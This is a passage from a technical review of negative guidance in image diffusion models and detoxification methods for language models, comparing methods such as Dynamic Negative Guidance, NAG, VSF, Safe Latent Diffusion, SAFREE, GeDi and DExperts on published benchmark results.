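|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | −0.57 | 5.7 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | −12 | 40 |
| ⅓ or more | none | none |

At λ = 0.1 the result is sensible: the centre has moved away from 1 and the images are a little more varied. At 0.3 the centre is six of the original standard deviations away, where the generator would almost never have produced an image. At ⅓ the inverse variance reaches zero. Above that it is negative, so the formula's values keep growing with distance from the centre in both directions. Their total is infinite, so the formula no longer describes a distribution, because no rescaling can make the probabilities add up to 1.

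The limit depends on how wide the two curves are. In general λ must stay below

unwanted variance / (variance of all images − unwanted variance)

so a narrower unwanted concept has a lower limit. If the unwanted images had a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the formula would fail at about λ = 0.026.

At strength λ = 1, the sampler works at first because the early noise makes the two curves almost equally wide. Adding noise of variance v to both curves raises the limit on λ to (1 + v)/3, so the calculation is valid until v falls below 2. After that, each step pushes the image outward. The final image is extreme but finite because the sampler takes a finite number of steps.

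Koulischer and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from examples this simple. Real images have thousands of dimensions and a far more complicated distribution, and negative prompting has proved useful in practice. They got recognisable pictures from Stable Diffusion using strengths between 1.7 and 3.4.

### Letting the strength follow the picture

Their alternative, Dynamic Negative Guidance, starts from a different target. Let p be the probability that a given image shows the unwanted concept. The images to keep are then distributed in proportion to

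(all) × (1 − p)

This is always a proper distribution, because 1 − p never exceeds 1. To guide a diffusion model toward it, we need the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of log(1 − p) is minus the gradient of p, divided by 1 − p. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, and by Bayes' rule the gradient of log p is the unwanted score minus the neutral score. Putting these together gives

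guided = neutral − λ₀ × p/(1 − p) × (unwanted − neutral)

This is ordinary negative guidance with variable strength. When λ₀ is 1, the strength is about 0.01 for an image with a 1% chance of showing the unwanted concept, 1 for an image with a 50% chance and 9 for one with a 90% chance.

The next table applies both rules to the bell curves, assuming that a fifth of all images are unwanted and the images no longer contain noise. A negative push moves the image left and a positive push moves it right.

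| Position of image | p | Push at constant λ = 1 | Push under the dynamic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.00001 | −4 | −0.00004 |
| 0 | 0.24 | −1 | −0.32 |
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 0.03 | +2 | +0.07 |

Constant guidance pushes hardest at −4, where the image is almost certainly harmless, and least at 1, the centre of the unwanted images. The dynamic rule does not push at −4 and acts mainly around 0 and 1.

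The generator doesn't supply p, so Koulischer and colleagues estimate it during generation. They start from a guess, such as 1%. At each step, they compare the new noisy image with two predictions of it, one from the unwanted condition and one from the baseline. They raise p if the image is closer to the unwanted prediction and lower it if the image is closer to the baseline prediction. Both predictions are already available, so the estimate takes little extra computation. It needs two more settings, one to damp random fluctuations and one to bias p slightly upward, because evidence against the unwanted concept tends to be much larger than evidence for it.

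Tests of the method removed one class of image at a time from two standard collections: the digits 0 to 3 from MNIST (handwritten digits), and aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats from CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes). A generator of all the classes supplied the baseline prediction, and a generator of the forbidden class alone supplied the unwanted one. A classifier then counted the forbidden images that remained and checked whether the other nine classes still appeared equally often.

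When the settings allowed very few forbidden images through, the dynamic method kept the remaining classes better balanced and achieved a better FID than either ordinary negative prompting or Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method for blocking unsafe images. This held for all eight classes. The results of ordinary negative prompting also varied widely between classes. Safe Latent Diffusion could achieve a better FID than the dynamic method when the settings allowed more forbidden images through, for example when aeroplanes made up about 3% of the output instead of the original 10%.

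The dynamic method still caused some unintended suppression. When only the digit 0 was forbidden, the generator drew too many 1s and 7s, which look least like a 0, and too few 2s and 5s, which look more like a 0.

Koulischer and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2 directly for unintended changes. They wrote five prompts that tend to produce certain objects without naming them. One described a classic British breakfast, which usually comes with eggs. They generated images from the same prompt and random noise with a related negative prompt ("Egg, sausage") and with an unrelated one ("The view of a skyline"). The unrelated prompt should change nothing, because the breakfast picture has no skyline to remove.

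With ordinary negative prompting, an unrelated negative prompt can still change the picture. In one case it altered a tea cup. In another, adding the negative prompt "Kids playing football" to a prompt for a medieval feast removed all the people from the hall, most likely because of the word "Kids". The dynamic method mostly left such pictures unchanged, because its estimate of the probability that the image matched the negative prompt stayed close to zero. It removed eggs about as well as ordinary negative prompting did.

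The change in each guided picture was measured by its CLIP similarity to the unguided version. A selective method should produce higher similarity for unrelated negative prompts than for related ones. Averaged over the five prompts, this gap was about 0.05 for the dynamic method and 0.01 for ordinary negative prompting. By this measure, ordinary negative prompting altered pictures almost as much when the negative prompt was irrelevant as when it was relevant.

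The test used only 32 images per setting, and Koulischer and colleagues chose separate settings for each prompt. They did not use a classifier to check whether the eggs were gone. They also point out that the dynamic method gives the user less control. Raising the strength of an ordinary negative prompt always moves the picture further from the original, but with the dynamic method a higher starting strength can end up following the same course as a lower one.

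Their measurements also suggest that no fixed range of steps, including the recommended 5 to 15, suits every case. The estimated probability rose at different steps for different prompts, and even for different pictures from the same prompt.

### Generators that take only a few steps

Ordinary negative prompting fails in many newer generators, which are trained to finish a picture in one to eight steps. In a generator that takes many steps, the predictions from the prompt and the negative prompt both stay close to the same half-finished picture, so their difference is a small correction. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (Chen, Bandyopadhyay et al., 2025) shows that after a single large step, the two predictions are different pictures, and extrapolating from one to the other produces artefacts. In an example from *VSF*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo ran for four steps with a prompt describing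 a Canadian winter landscape and a negative prompt that included "lake". The lake remained and the trees were heavily oversaturated.

Several methods avoid this by subtracting in the network's attention layers instead of subtracting finished predictions. At each of these layers, every patch of the picture receives a weighted sum of information from the words of the prompt, written Z⁺ for the wanted prompt and Z⁻ for the negative prompt. A 2024 method called NASA (Negative-Away Steer Attention) replaces Z⁺ with Z⁺ − φ × Z⁻, where φ is the strength. Later layers then receive values unlike those in training, and at higher strengths the picture breaks up.

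Normalized Attention Guidance (NAG) adds limits. It begins with the familiar extrapolation,

Z⁺ + φ × (Z⁺ − Z⁻)

then shrinks the result for any patch where it has grown too large relative to Z⁺, and finally blends it with Z⁺. When Chen and colleagues left out the shrinking and the blending, quality fell rapidly above φ = 5. With both in place, pictures kept their structure and colour at φ = 20 in their examples, although FID and the ImageReward score were best between 4 and 8.

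Chen and colleagues used the same negative prompt, "Low resolution, blurry", for every picture in their main tests. On Flux Schnell, a four-step generator, NAG raised the CLIP score from 31.4 to 32.0 and lowered FID from 25.5 to 24.5. Both measures also improved on the six other generators they tested without ordinary guidance. These figures show that NAG improves general quality and the match to the wanted prompt, but they don't measure how often it removes a named object. For removal, the paper provides sample pictures. In one, with the prompt asking for an elegant dress under the sea and the negative prompt "Woman", the woman fades as the strength rises until only the dress is left. The paper also shows failures in which the unwanted quality partly survives.

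Value Sign Flip (VSF), the method that gives *VSF* its title, makes the strength depend on the patch. It puts the words of both prompts into one list, so that they compete for each patch's attention, and reverses the sign of whatever the negative words contribute. If W is the share of attention that goes to the wanted words, the patch receives

W × Z⁺ − α × (1 − W) × Z⁻

where α sets the overall strength. A patch that is turning into an umbrella gives more attention to the negative word "umbrella" and so gets a larger subtraction. This is close in spirit to Dynamic Negative Guidance, with attention standing in for the estimated probability, but it works patch by patch instead of on the whole picture.

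The VSF paper tested removal with 200 deliberately difficult prompt pairs, in which the unwanted item is an essential part of the wanted one, such as the wheels of a bicycle. A Llama 4 model judged two generated pictures for each pair. All the rows below come from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo except the last, which comes from a generator that takes 28 steps.

| Method | Unwanted part absent | Wanted prompt followed | Quality (0–1) |
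|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 19.5% | 99.0% | 0.968 |
| NAG, published settings | 22.0% | 99.3% | 0.968 |
| NAG, stronger settings | 32.0% | 97.5% | 0.901 |
| NASA | 38.0% | 97.0% | 0.867 |
| VSF, gentler settings | 42.0% | 98.0% | 0.986 |
| VSF, stronger settings | 54.5% | 87.0% | 0.952 |
| Ordinary negative prompting | 30.0% | 100% | 0.956 |

Without guidance, 19.5% of pictures already lacked the unwanted part, partly because some of the wanted prompts hint at its absence with words such as "empty". VSF at its stronger settings removed the part most often, but the part still appeared almost half the time. With those settings, 13% of pictures did not follow the wanted prompt, compared with 1% without guidance.

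The Llama judge also usually scored quality higher than people did on a hand-labelled sample, though its removal judgments matched theirs 85% of the time. The human labels covered only ten pairs of prompts. VSF still led in removal under these labels, with 55% at the gentler settings against 25% for the stronger version of NAG. But its quality score was 0.82, below the 0.90 for NAG at its published settings, whereas the Llama model had scored VSF higher.

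Some newer generators can follow a negative instruction in the prompt itself, without subtraction. The VSF paper tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles both language and images, on the same requests, adding "but with no" and the unwanted part to the end of each. GPT-4o left the part out 70.5% of the time and followed the wanted prompt 97.8% of the time, although each picture took 47 seconds instead of VSF's three. A generator that understands negation can therefore do better than any of the guidance methods in this comparison.

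### Subtracting only what the wanted prompt does not share

All the methods so far subtract everything the negative prompt contributes, including what it has in common with the wanted prompt. An easel and a painter outdoors belong to the same kind of scene, so removing all of Z⁻ for "easel" also removes some of the painter. Zheng and Maleki describe an earlier remedy called Perp-Neg, which subtracts only the part of the negative prediction that is perpendicular to the wanted prediction. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, apply the same geometry inside the attention layers:

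Z⁺ − α × (the part of Z⁻ at right angles to Z⁺)

If Z⁻ points in exactly the same direction as Z⁺, there is nothing left to subtract and the picture does not change. When Ko and colleagues subtracted all of Z⁻ instead, the pictures turned into noise before the unwanted object disappeared.

The calculation of Z⁻ also has to use the half-finished picture from the wanted prompt, so that both prompts refer to the same places. Without this, the guidance left distortions in the shape of a handbag or a lamppost. The choice of attention signal matters too. When Ko and colleagues tried the same subtraction on a different signal, with a bicycle as the wanted object and "window" as the negative prompt, the bicycle disappeared.

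Their benchmark has 200 prompts, each paired with an object that the generator FLUX-dev often adds unasked, such as a bathtub in a bathroom or a stethoscope on a doctor. Qwen3-VL-8B judged whether the object was absent and rated the match to the wanted prompt and the picture quality from 1 to 5. Its judgments about removal agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Each cell gives the removal rate, the prompt match and the quality.

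| Method | FLUX-dev, 28 steps | Flux Schnell, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 14.4%, 4.69, 4.73 | 24.5%, 4.76, 4.48 |
| "Without …" added to the prompt | 3.9%, 4.68, 4.77 | 4.1%, 4.74, 4.51 |
| Ordinary negative prompting | 71.1%, 4.30, 3.91 | 31.4%, 4.53, 2.46 |
| NASA | 66.6%, 4.32, 4.29 | 66.4%, 4.47, 4.07 |
| NAG | 66.6%, 4.71, 4.66 | 58.3%, 4.83, 4.45 |
| VSF | 41.0%, 3.38, 3.90 | 26.6%, 4.04, 4.16 |
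| Orthogonal guidance | 86.9%, 4.64, 4.63 | 85.3%, 4.67, 4.39 |

Adding phrases such as "without a bathtub" to the prompt made the unwanted objects more common on both generators, whereas a similar instruction had the opposite effect on GPT-4o. Ordinary negative prompting worked fairly well over 28 steps but clearly reduced image quality. Over four steps, it removed few objects and ruined many pictures, as Chen and colleagues had predicted. Orthogonal guidance removed the most objects on both generators, and its pictures scored within 0.1 points of the unguided ones on the other two measures. NAG matched the wanted prompt slightly better but removed fewer objects.

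VSF scored well below NAG in Ko and colleagues' tests, which is surprising because it had easily beaten NAG in its own researchers' tests. On Flux Schnell, it barely improved on no guidance. The VSF researchers had also tried Flux Schnell, where they had to exaggerate the negative prompt's internal representation before applying the method. They reported a rise in removal from 22% to 41% on their own prompts. Ko and colleagues used the official VSF code, with strengths of 8 and 6.

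Three differences could explain the reversal. The studies used different generators, VSF tested the removal of essential parts while most of the objects in the newer benchmark are optional, and each team chose the settings for its competitors' methods. No one has yet separated the effects of these differences, so a removal rate measured on one generator is a poor guide to the rate on another, and a method's lead in its own paper deserves some skepticism. So do the results for orthogonal guidance, which so far come from the team that designed both the method and the benchmark.

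A study with 111 participants supports their ranking on FLUX-dev. Participants saw pictures from five methods and selected every one that lacked the unwanted object and still matched the prompt. They selected 71% of the pictures from orthogonal guidance, 52% from Qwen-Image-Edit, 46% from NAG and 36% from ordinary negative prompting. Qwen-Image-Edit works differently, by removing the object from a finished picture. Editing models tend to preserve the picture's layout, so they do poorly with objects such as windows, whose removal means redrawing much of the scene.

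Orthogonal guidance does worst on places and events, where the unwanted object is part of the setting. In a photography studio, for example, the softbox lights remained partly visible. The benchmark contains only objects that FLUX-dev drew in at least two of four trial pictures, so it doesn't test negative prompts that name something that would not have appeared anyway. Ordinary negative prompting emptied the medieval hall when given such a prompt.

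## Negative guidance used to block unsafe images

Users usually write a negative prompt with a particular object in mind, but an operator who uses the same arithmetic as a safety filter applies it to every request, including harmless ones. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known filter of this kind, SLD, for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### How Safe Latent Diffusion works

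The unwanted condition in SLD is a written list of 20 terms, including hate, violence, nudity, drug use, theft and vandalism. Operators can add or delete terms. Because the method could also be used for censorship, Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who uses it to publish which content it suppresses.

At each step the network makes three predictions: one without a prompt (neutral), one with the user's prompt (prompted) and one with the list (unsafe). SLD combines them as

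guided = neutral + s × (prompted − neutral − μ × (unsafe − neutral))

where s is the ordinary guidance strength. The new part is μ, which takes a separate value for each of the thousands of numbers that make up the compressed picture:

μ = min(1, scale × |prompted − unsafe|) where prompted − unsafe is below a threshold

μ = 0 everywhere else

The original paper prints a maximum instead of the minimum, but its text describes a cap. The method aims to apply guidance only to the parts of the picture that are heading toward unsafe content, which are supposed to be where the prompted and unsafe predictions are close. But the test uses the signed gap between them, so a prompted value far below the unsafe one also passes.

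SLD's warm-up setting leaves the first steps unguided so that the composition can form. Its momentum setting adds a fraction of a running average of earlier corrections, which strengthens any correction that keeps pointing the same way. This average builds up during the warm-up, before SLD applies any corrections.

Schramowski and colleagues propose four settings. The last four columns give the value of μ for four sizes of the gap, prompted − unsafe.

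| Setting | Warm-up steps | Scale | Threshold | Momentum | −0.001 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In practice μ is close to an on-off switch, and the threshold determines how much of the image it affects. At the maximum setting it affects nearly everything. If μ is 1 throughout, and ignoring momentum, the formula reduces to neutral + s × (prompted − unsafe), which differs from an ordinary negative prompt only in its baseline. Schramowski and colleagues also noticed the resemblance to negative prompting in their images. The weak setting could remove superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. For a prompt that produced nudity, the medium setting tended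 to add something like a bikini, and the stronger settings something closer to a dress.

### Results on the original test set

To measure the effect, Schramowski and colleagues assembled Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion. They searched a public gallery for 26 keywords in seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and kept the prompts used to generate the closest-matching images. Perspective API rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter that looks for bad words would miss most of them.

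They generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if the nudity classifier NudeNet or the broader inappropriate-content classifier Q16 flagged it. They also measured FID and CLIP distance on ordinary COCO captions, where lower is better for both.

| Setting | Inappropriate images | FID | CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | 39% | 14.43 | 0.75 |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 | 0.75 |
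| Medium | 19% | 16.90 | 0.75 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 | 0.76 |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.76 | 0.76 |

An ordinary negative prompt containing the same list left 18%, so only the strong and maximum settings did clearly better. The remaining 9% may be mostly false alarms, since Q16 wrongly flags harmless images at about that rate. Some prompts also do much worse than the average. Among 25 of these prompts, the worst would be expected to produce inappropriate images 96% of the time without guidance and 60% of the time at the maximum setting.

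The loss of quality looked small. In a user study, about 60% of judgments rated the guided picture as equal to or better than the unguided one, both in quality and in match to the prompt. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that users slightly preferred SLD's pictures, but the 60% includes ties, and users preferred the unguided picture in about 40% of judgments.

Across 50 countries, an average of 35% of the pictures generated without guidance from the prompt "<country> body" showed explicit nudity. For Japan, the figure was over 75%. The strong guidance setting cut the average to about 9% and Japan's rate to about 12%. Countries with high rates before guidance still tended to have higher rates afterwards.

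### SAFREE and safe denoisers

All these figures date from 2022. Most later comparisons still use Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they test SLD against newer filters that also leave the generator's weights unchanged.

SAFREE (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) edits the prompt instead of subtracting a prediction. It treats the numerical representations of a list of unsafe phrases as directions that span an unsafe region. To find which words pull the user's prompt toward that region, it deletes each word in turn and checks whether the rest of the prompt moves unusually far away from it. It then removes the unsafe component from the representations of those words and leaves the other words unchanged. SAFREE applies the edited prompt for more steps when the edit is large, and it also weakens some low-frequency signals inside the network. On I2P, nudity appeared in 17.8% of images without a filter, 11.5%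 with SLD at its maximum setting and 3.4% with SAFREE.

A safe denoiser returns to subtraction but derives the strength from a target. In the account given in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), the method, which Kim and colleagues published in 2025, divides the training images into a large safe set and a small unsafe one. For any noisy picture, an ideal network predicts the average of all the training images that could lie beneath the noise. If a share p of that average comes from unsafe images, then

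average = (1 − p) × safe + p × unsafe

and solving for the safe part gives

safe = average + p/(1 − p) × (average − unsafe)

Dynamic Negative Guidance uses the same weight. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) points out that computing this weight exactly is infeasible because it requires comparing the noisy image with most of the training set at every step. Working versions rely on a collection of unsafe reference images instead. Safety-Guided Flow (SGF) is a later extension of the method.

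### Blocking the content or losing the picture

Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared all of these filters on the 60 I2P prompts per category that Q16 rated most harmful. A Qwen3-VL-8B model classified the images, labelling them "irrelevant" if they no longer contained the kind of subject the category concerns, such as a person for nudity. Its labels matched human ones 83% of the time, and least often for harassment (70%). The table shows averages across the seven categories.

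| Filter | Clearly harmful | Irrelevant | Safe or partly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 2% | 35% |
| SLD, weak | 50% | 14% | 36% |
| SLD, medium | 39% | 18% | 42% |
| SLD, strong | 27% | 28% | 45% |
| SLD, maximum | 22% | 38% | 40% |
| SAFREE | 42% | 4% | 55% |
| SAFREE with safe denoiser | 16% | 26% | 58% |
| SAFREE with SGF | 18% | 32% | 50% |
| Kil and colleagues' method | 12% | 14% | 74% |

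Moving SLD from its strong to its maximum setting removes a little more harmful content, but the increase in irrelevant pictures is twice the decrease in harmful ones. An operator who cares only about keeping harmful images off a site could accept that. Some of the irrelevant pictures are coherent images of something else, so the column for irrelevant pictures isn't a count of ruined ones.

Strong negative guidance can reduce an image to noise, and older safety classifiers can miss the failure. Kil and colleagues show examples in which NudeNet scored such noise as safe because it detected no human features. The 2022 SLD results relied on NudeNet and Q16, and measured image quality only on harmless captions. Some of SLD's apparent success at its higher settings may therefore have come from damaged images, but nobody has checked how much.

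The averages also hide opposite failures at the same setting, so no single strength would fix both. SLD at maximum made 87% of pictures irrelevant for self-harm prompts and left 5% safe or partly safe, but for shocking images it made none irrelevant and left 73% clearly harmful.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) attributes failures in negative-guidance filters to their reliance on a single unsafe description for several tasks. In most of these filters, that description defines what to avoid, detects it in the partly generated image, sets the direction of the correction and determines how long the correction lasts. This works when the unsafe content closely matches the description. When harmful and harmless content are entangled, the description can be too weak a signal to remove the harmful content or so broad that it also removes harmless content.

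An experiment by Kil and colleagues supports this. Their method breaks each category into narrower groups (violence becomes blood, weapons, fighting and severe injury), finds where each group is emerging in the picture, and pushes that region toward a safe counterpart such as "clothed person". When they averaged the groups into one description per category and changed nothing else, the share of safe or partly safe pictures fell from 74% to 68%. Long lists hurt SAFREE more. With all seven categories loaded at once, its share fell from 55% to 42% overall and from 82% to 25% for shocking images.

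*Decoupled Safety Control* adds a decision at every step to an existing filter. If a proposed correction overlaps with the user's request, the program subtracts the overlap, and if no correction looks reliable, it uses the original filter. On CoPro, another set of prompts covering the same seven categories, SLD alone reduced the rate of inappropriate images from 22% to 17%, and adding the decision step reduced it to 13%. For SAFREE, the addition reduced the rate from 15% to 9% according to the classifier, but only from 13% to 11% according to human labels.

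The cap on μ prevents a worse kind of overshoot. Schramowski and colleagues had argued that the cap makes a very large scale harmless. Kil and colleagues removed it and tried scales from 5 to 500 on sexual content. Each SLD setting did best at a scale of 50 or 100, with 80% to 88% of pictures safe or partly safe. At 500, 33% to 85% of pictures were irrelevant, depending on the setting. This stress test used a modified method and 60 prompts, so its results don't describe SLD as released.

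Newer generators may need different filters. On Stable Diffusion 3, SAFREE raised the share of safe or partly safe pictures only from 41% to 48%, and adding a safe denoiser lowered it to 43%. Kil and colleagues' method reached 65%, but it was slower. On the older generator, it took 5.3 times as long as using no filter, compared with about 3.4 times for SLD. All of these filters fail more often when users deliberately try to evade them.

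### What happens to harmless prompts

A filter that alters harmless pictures is like a chatbot that refuses harmless questions. Yoon and colleagues in 2024 and Kil and colleagues in 2026 both measured this effect on COCO captions. They computed FID against the same generator's unfiltered pictures, so a higher value means the filter changed harmless output more. The two studies' FID values are on different scales, so they can be compared only within a column.

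| Filter | FID, 2024 | CLIP score, 2024 | FID, 2026 | CLIP score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.3 | – | 26.8 |
| SLD, medium | 31.5 | 31.0 | 12.3 | 26.0 |
| SLD, strong | 40.9 | 29.6 | 14.6 | 25.2 |
| SLD, maximum | 50.5 | 28.5 | 18.5 | 24.4 |
| SAFREE | 36.4 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 26.4 |

In both studies, each higher SLD setting changed harmless pictures more and made them match their captions less well. The 2022 paper had reported almost no loss in caption match. The studies differ on whether SAFREE changes harmless pictures more than SLD's medium setting does, but in both, SAFREE's pictures matched their captions better. Adding a safe denoiser to SAFREE reduced its FID in the 2026 study to 7.4.

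These averages cover whole collections of images, so an operator can't use them to work out how many harmless requests produced visibly altered or blank images, which is what users would complain about.

SAFREE can flag words in a harmless prompt because it compares each word with the others in the prompt, not with a fixed standard of harm. Yoon and colleagues tested blanking the flagged words instead of editing them. On harmless captions, blanking gave slightly worse results than editing, with an FID of 37.6 against 36.5 and a CLIP score of 30.9 against 31.1.

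In a test by Kil and colleagues, applying negative guidance only at some steps blocked more unsafe images than applying it at every step, and harmless images matched their captions better. They switched the guidance on only when the prompt and the unsafe description were pushing the picture in similar enough directions. The cosine similarity they required was between 0.35 and 0.6, depending on the category, where 1 would mean the same direction. Leaving the guidance on at every step lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions from 25.5 to 24.0, compared with 26.5 for the unfiltered generator. It also lowered the share of safe or partly safe pictures on the harmful prompts from 74% to 64%.

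### Models already trained to forget

Developers can also remove a concept by further training, which changes the generator's weights. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that adding guidance to a model trained this way often doesn't give the combined protection of both methods.

The experiments started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 models trained with DUO, a method that uses pairs of unsafe and safe images. A setting, β, controls how far training may move the model. A lower β makes the model forget more and makes its pictures differ more from the original model's. The experiments then added either SLD at its medium setting or SAFREE, with written lists of unsafe phrases. The tests used 95 prompts designed to produce nudity and 150 violent prompts from I2P. The table gives the percentage of images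 that NudeNet (for nudity) or Q16 (for violence) judged safe.

| β | Nudity: DUO alone | With SLD | With SLD, learned | Violence: DUO alone | With SLD | With SLD, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 61 | 56 | 62 |
| 500 | 93 | 94 | 98 | 75 | 77 | 81 |
| 1000 | 72 | 72 | 99 | 61 | 76 | 88 |
| 2000 | 44 | 48 | 94 | 19 | 58 | 76 |

For nudity, the written list added between zero and five points. SAFREE lowered the safe share at two settings, from 93% to 84% at β = 500 and from 72% to 68% at β = 1000.

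Shin and colleagues' explanation is that training has taught the model to ignore explicit phrases such as "Sexual Acts". In SLD's formula, the unsafe prediction then hardly differs from the neutral one, which leaves little to subtract. The model can still produce nudity from other prompts, so the concept remains but is no longer connected to the words on the list.

Their remedy, shown in the "learned" columns, replaces the written list with a description learned from example images. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust one vector, used in place of a word, until it helps the model predict the noise in a set of harmful images. This takes about 15 minutes per model. Guidance away from that vector made 94% to 100% of the nudity pictures safe with SLD and 95% to 99% with SAFREE. A vector learned from one of the DUO models also worked on the other three.

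The learned vector requires a collection of harmful images, and it changes the pictures more than the written list does. For nudity at β = 1000, similarity to the original model's pictures was 0.74 with the written list and 0.63 with the learned vector, where 1 means identical. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because removing nudity changes the picture.

The paper's title overstates the result. For violence, the written list raised the safe share by 15 points at β = 1000 and by 39 points at β = 2000, where training had changed the model least. This fits the explanation, since phrases such as "with a gun" should keep more of their meaning in a lightly trained model. The nudity results fit it less well, because the list barely helped SLD there, even at β = 2000. Shin and colleagues inferred the cause from these outcomes and did not measure how far apart the two predictions were.

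In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues advised against removing all inappropriate material from training data, because Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) works only if the generator has learned what the listed terms look like. Yet they found that SLD worked even better on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of its training data. The filtering was incomplete and did not extend to the part of the system that reads the prompt, which may be why the terms still had an effect.

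A written safety filter can stop working after a change meant to make the generator safer. Operators who retrain a model need to test the filter again on the new version, because retraining alone can reduce harmful output even if the filter no longer works.

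## Detoxifying decoders and text by or about minority groups

Average scores on harmless requests can hide large differences in how well a model works for different people. For example, researchers have found that methods that made language models less toxic also made them worse at handling African-American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar, and harmless sentences that mention minority groups.

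Most of the evidence dates from 2021 and concerns methods that rely on trained models or classifiers instead of written descriptions. Two of them, GeDi and DExperts, use contrast much as a negative prompt does.

### How GeDi and DExperts work

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained a small language model on online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, with the label placed in front of each comment. During generation, the small model runs once after each label. If the labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a text belongs to the wanted class:

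P(wanted | text) = P(text | wanted) / (P(text | wanted) + P(text | unwanted))

GeDi computes this for every candidate next token (with a correction for the length of the text) and uses it to reweight a larger model's predictions:

guided ∝ P(large model) × P(wanted | text)^ω

P(wanted | text) is 1 minus the probability that the text is toxic, so at ω = 1 GeDi has the same target as Dynamic Negative Guidance for images. At that strength, it should barely affect text that is clearly harmless. But GeDi is usually run at ω = 30, where a token that leaves the text 99% likely to be non-toxic keeps 74% of its weight, and one that leaves it 90% likely keeps 4%. GeDi also deletes some of the lowest-scoring tokens.

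DExperts, the method of Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, uses two trained models. The expert learned from about 1.4 million comments that no rater had called toxic, and the anti-expert from about 160,000 that at least half the raters had. The guided logits are

base + α × (expert − anti-expert)

which multiplies each token's probability by (P(expert) / P(anti-expert))^α before rescaling. DExperts also applies a plausibility cut-off, based on the base model's predictions.

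Liu and colleagues also tried the anti-expert alone, with the base model in the expert's place. The resulting formula, (1 + α) × base − α × anti-expert, is the same as for negative guidance from a neutral baseline. They tested all these versions on 10,000 harmless prompts, generating 25 continuations per prompt. The second column gives the share of prompts for which Perspective API rated at least one continuation as toxic. The last column measures variety by the number of distinct three-token sequences relative to the length of the text.

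| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unguided | 52% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| GeDi | 22% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| Anti-expert alone, α = 2 | 19% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, α = 2 | 13% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

Subtracting the anti-expert alone reduces fluency and variety much more than using both the expert and the anti-expert. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a less effective contrast. The anti-expert learned to write online comments as well as toxic text, and the base model didn't, so the difference between them includes everything typical of a comment section. Most of that cancels when an expert trained on the same kind of comments is used as well.

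Guidance from a written description does not need labelled comments, but like guidance from a trained anti-expert, it penalises whatever is more probable under the unwanted condition, whether or not it is harmful. An anti-expert's associations come largely from raters' labels, while a description's come from whatever the model learned about text that people call toxic. Results for trained anti-experts therefore show what can go wrong with descriptions, but not how severe the failures would be.

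### Perplexity on tweets by and about minorities

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested GeDi, PPLM (plug and play language models) and two other methods on GPT-2 medium. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state during generation, much as classifier guidance adjusts an image. The other two methods were further training on non-toxic text and a filter that generates ten continuations and returns the least toxic. The study did not include DExperts.

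Liu and colleagues had used a separate model to measure the perplexity of generated text. Xu and colleagues instead measured the perplexity of existing tweets under each detoxified model, so a high value means the model would rarely write such a tweet. They used harmless tweets in white-aligned English (the usage typical of white Americans), versions of the same tweets in African American English (AAE), and 1,000 harmless tweets containing words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Mexican".

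Perplexity rose on all three sets, but more on AAE and on the tweets that mentioned minorities. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 on white-aligned English and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Because these factors apply to every token, they compound over a phrase. A typical ten-token phrase became about 1,700 times less probable in white-aligned English and about 2 million times less probable in the tweets that mentioned minorities.

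The perplexity gap between AAE and white-aligned English widened as detoxification grew stronger, for every method whose strength affects perplexity. Without guidance, perplexity was about three times as high on AAE. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's ω, the ratio rose to almost 400. A few words with almost no probability can produce a ratio like that, so it doesn't mean that the model had lost all of the dialect equally. The main comparison, however, used ω = 0.3, a hundredth of GeDi's published setting of 30, because 30 made perplexity nearly infinite.

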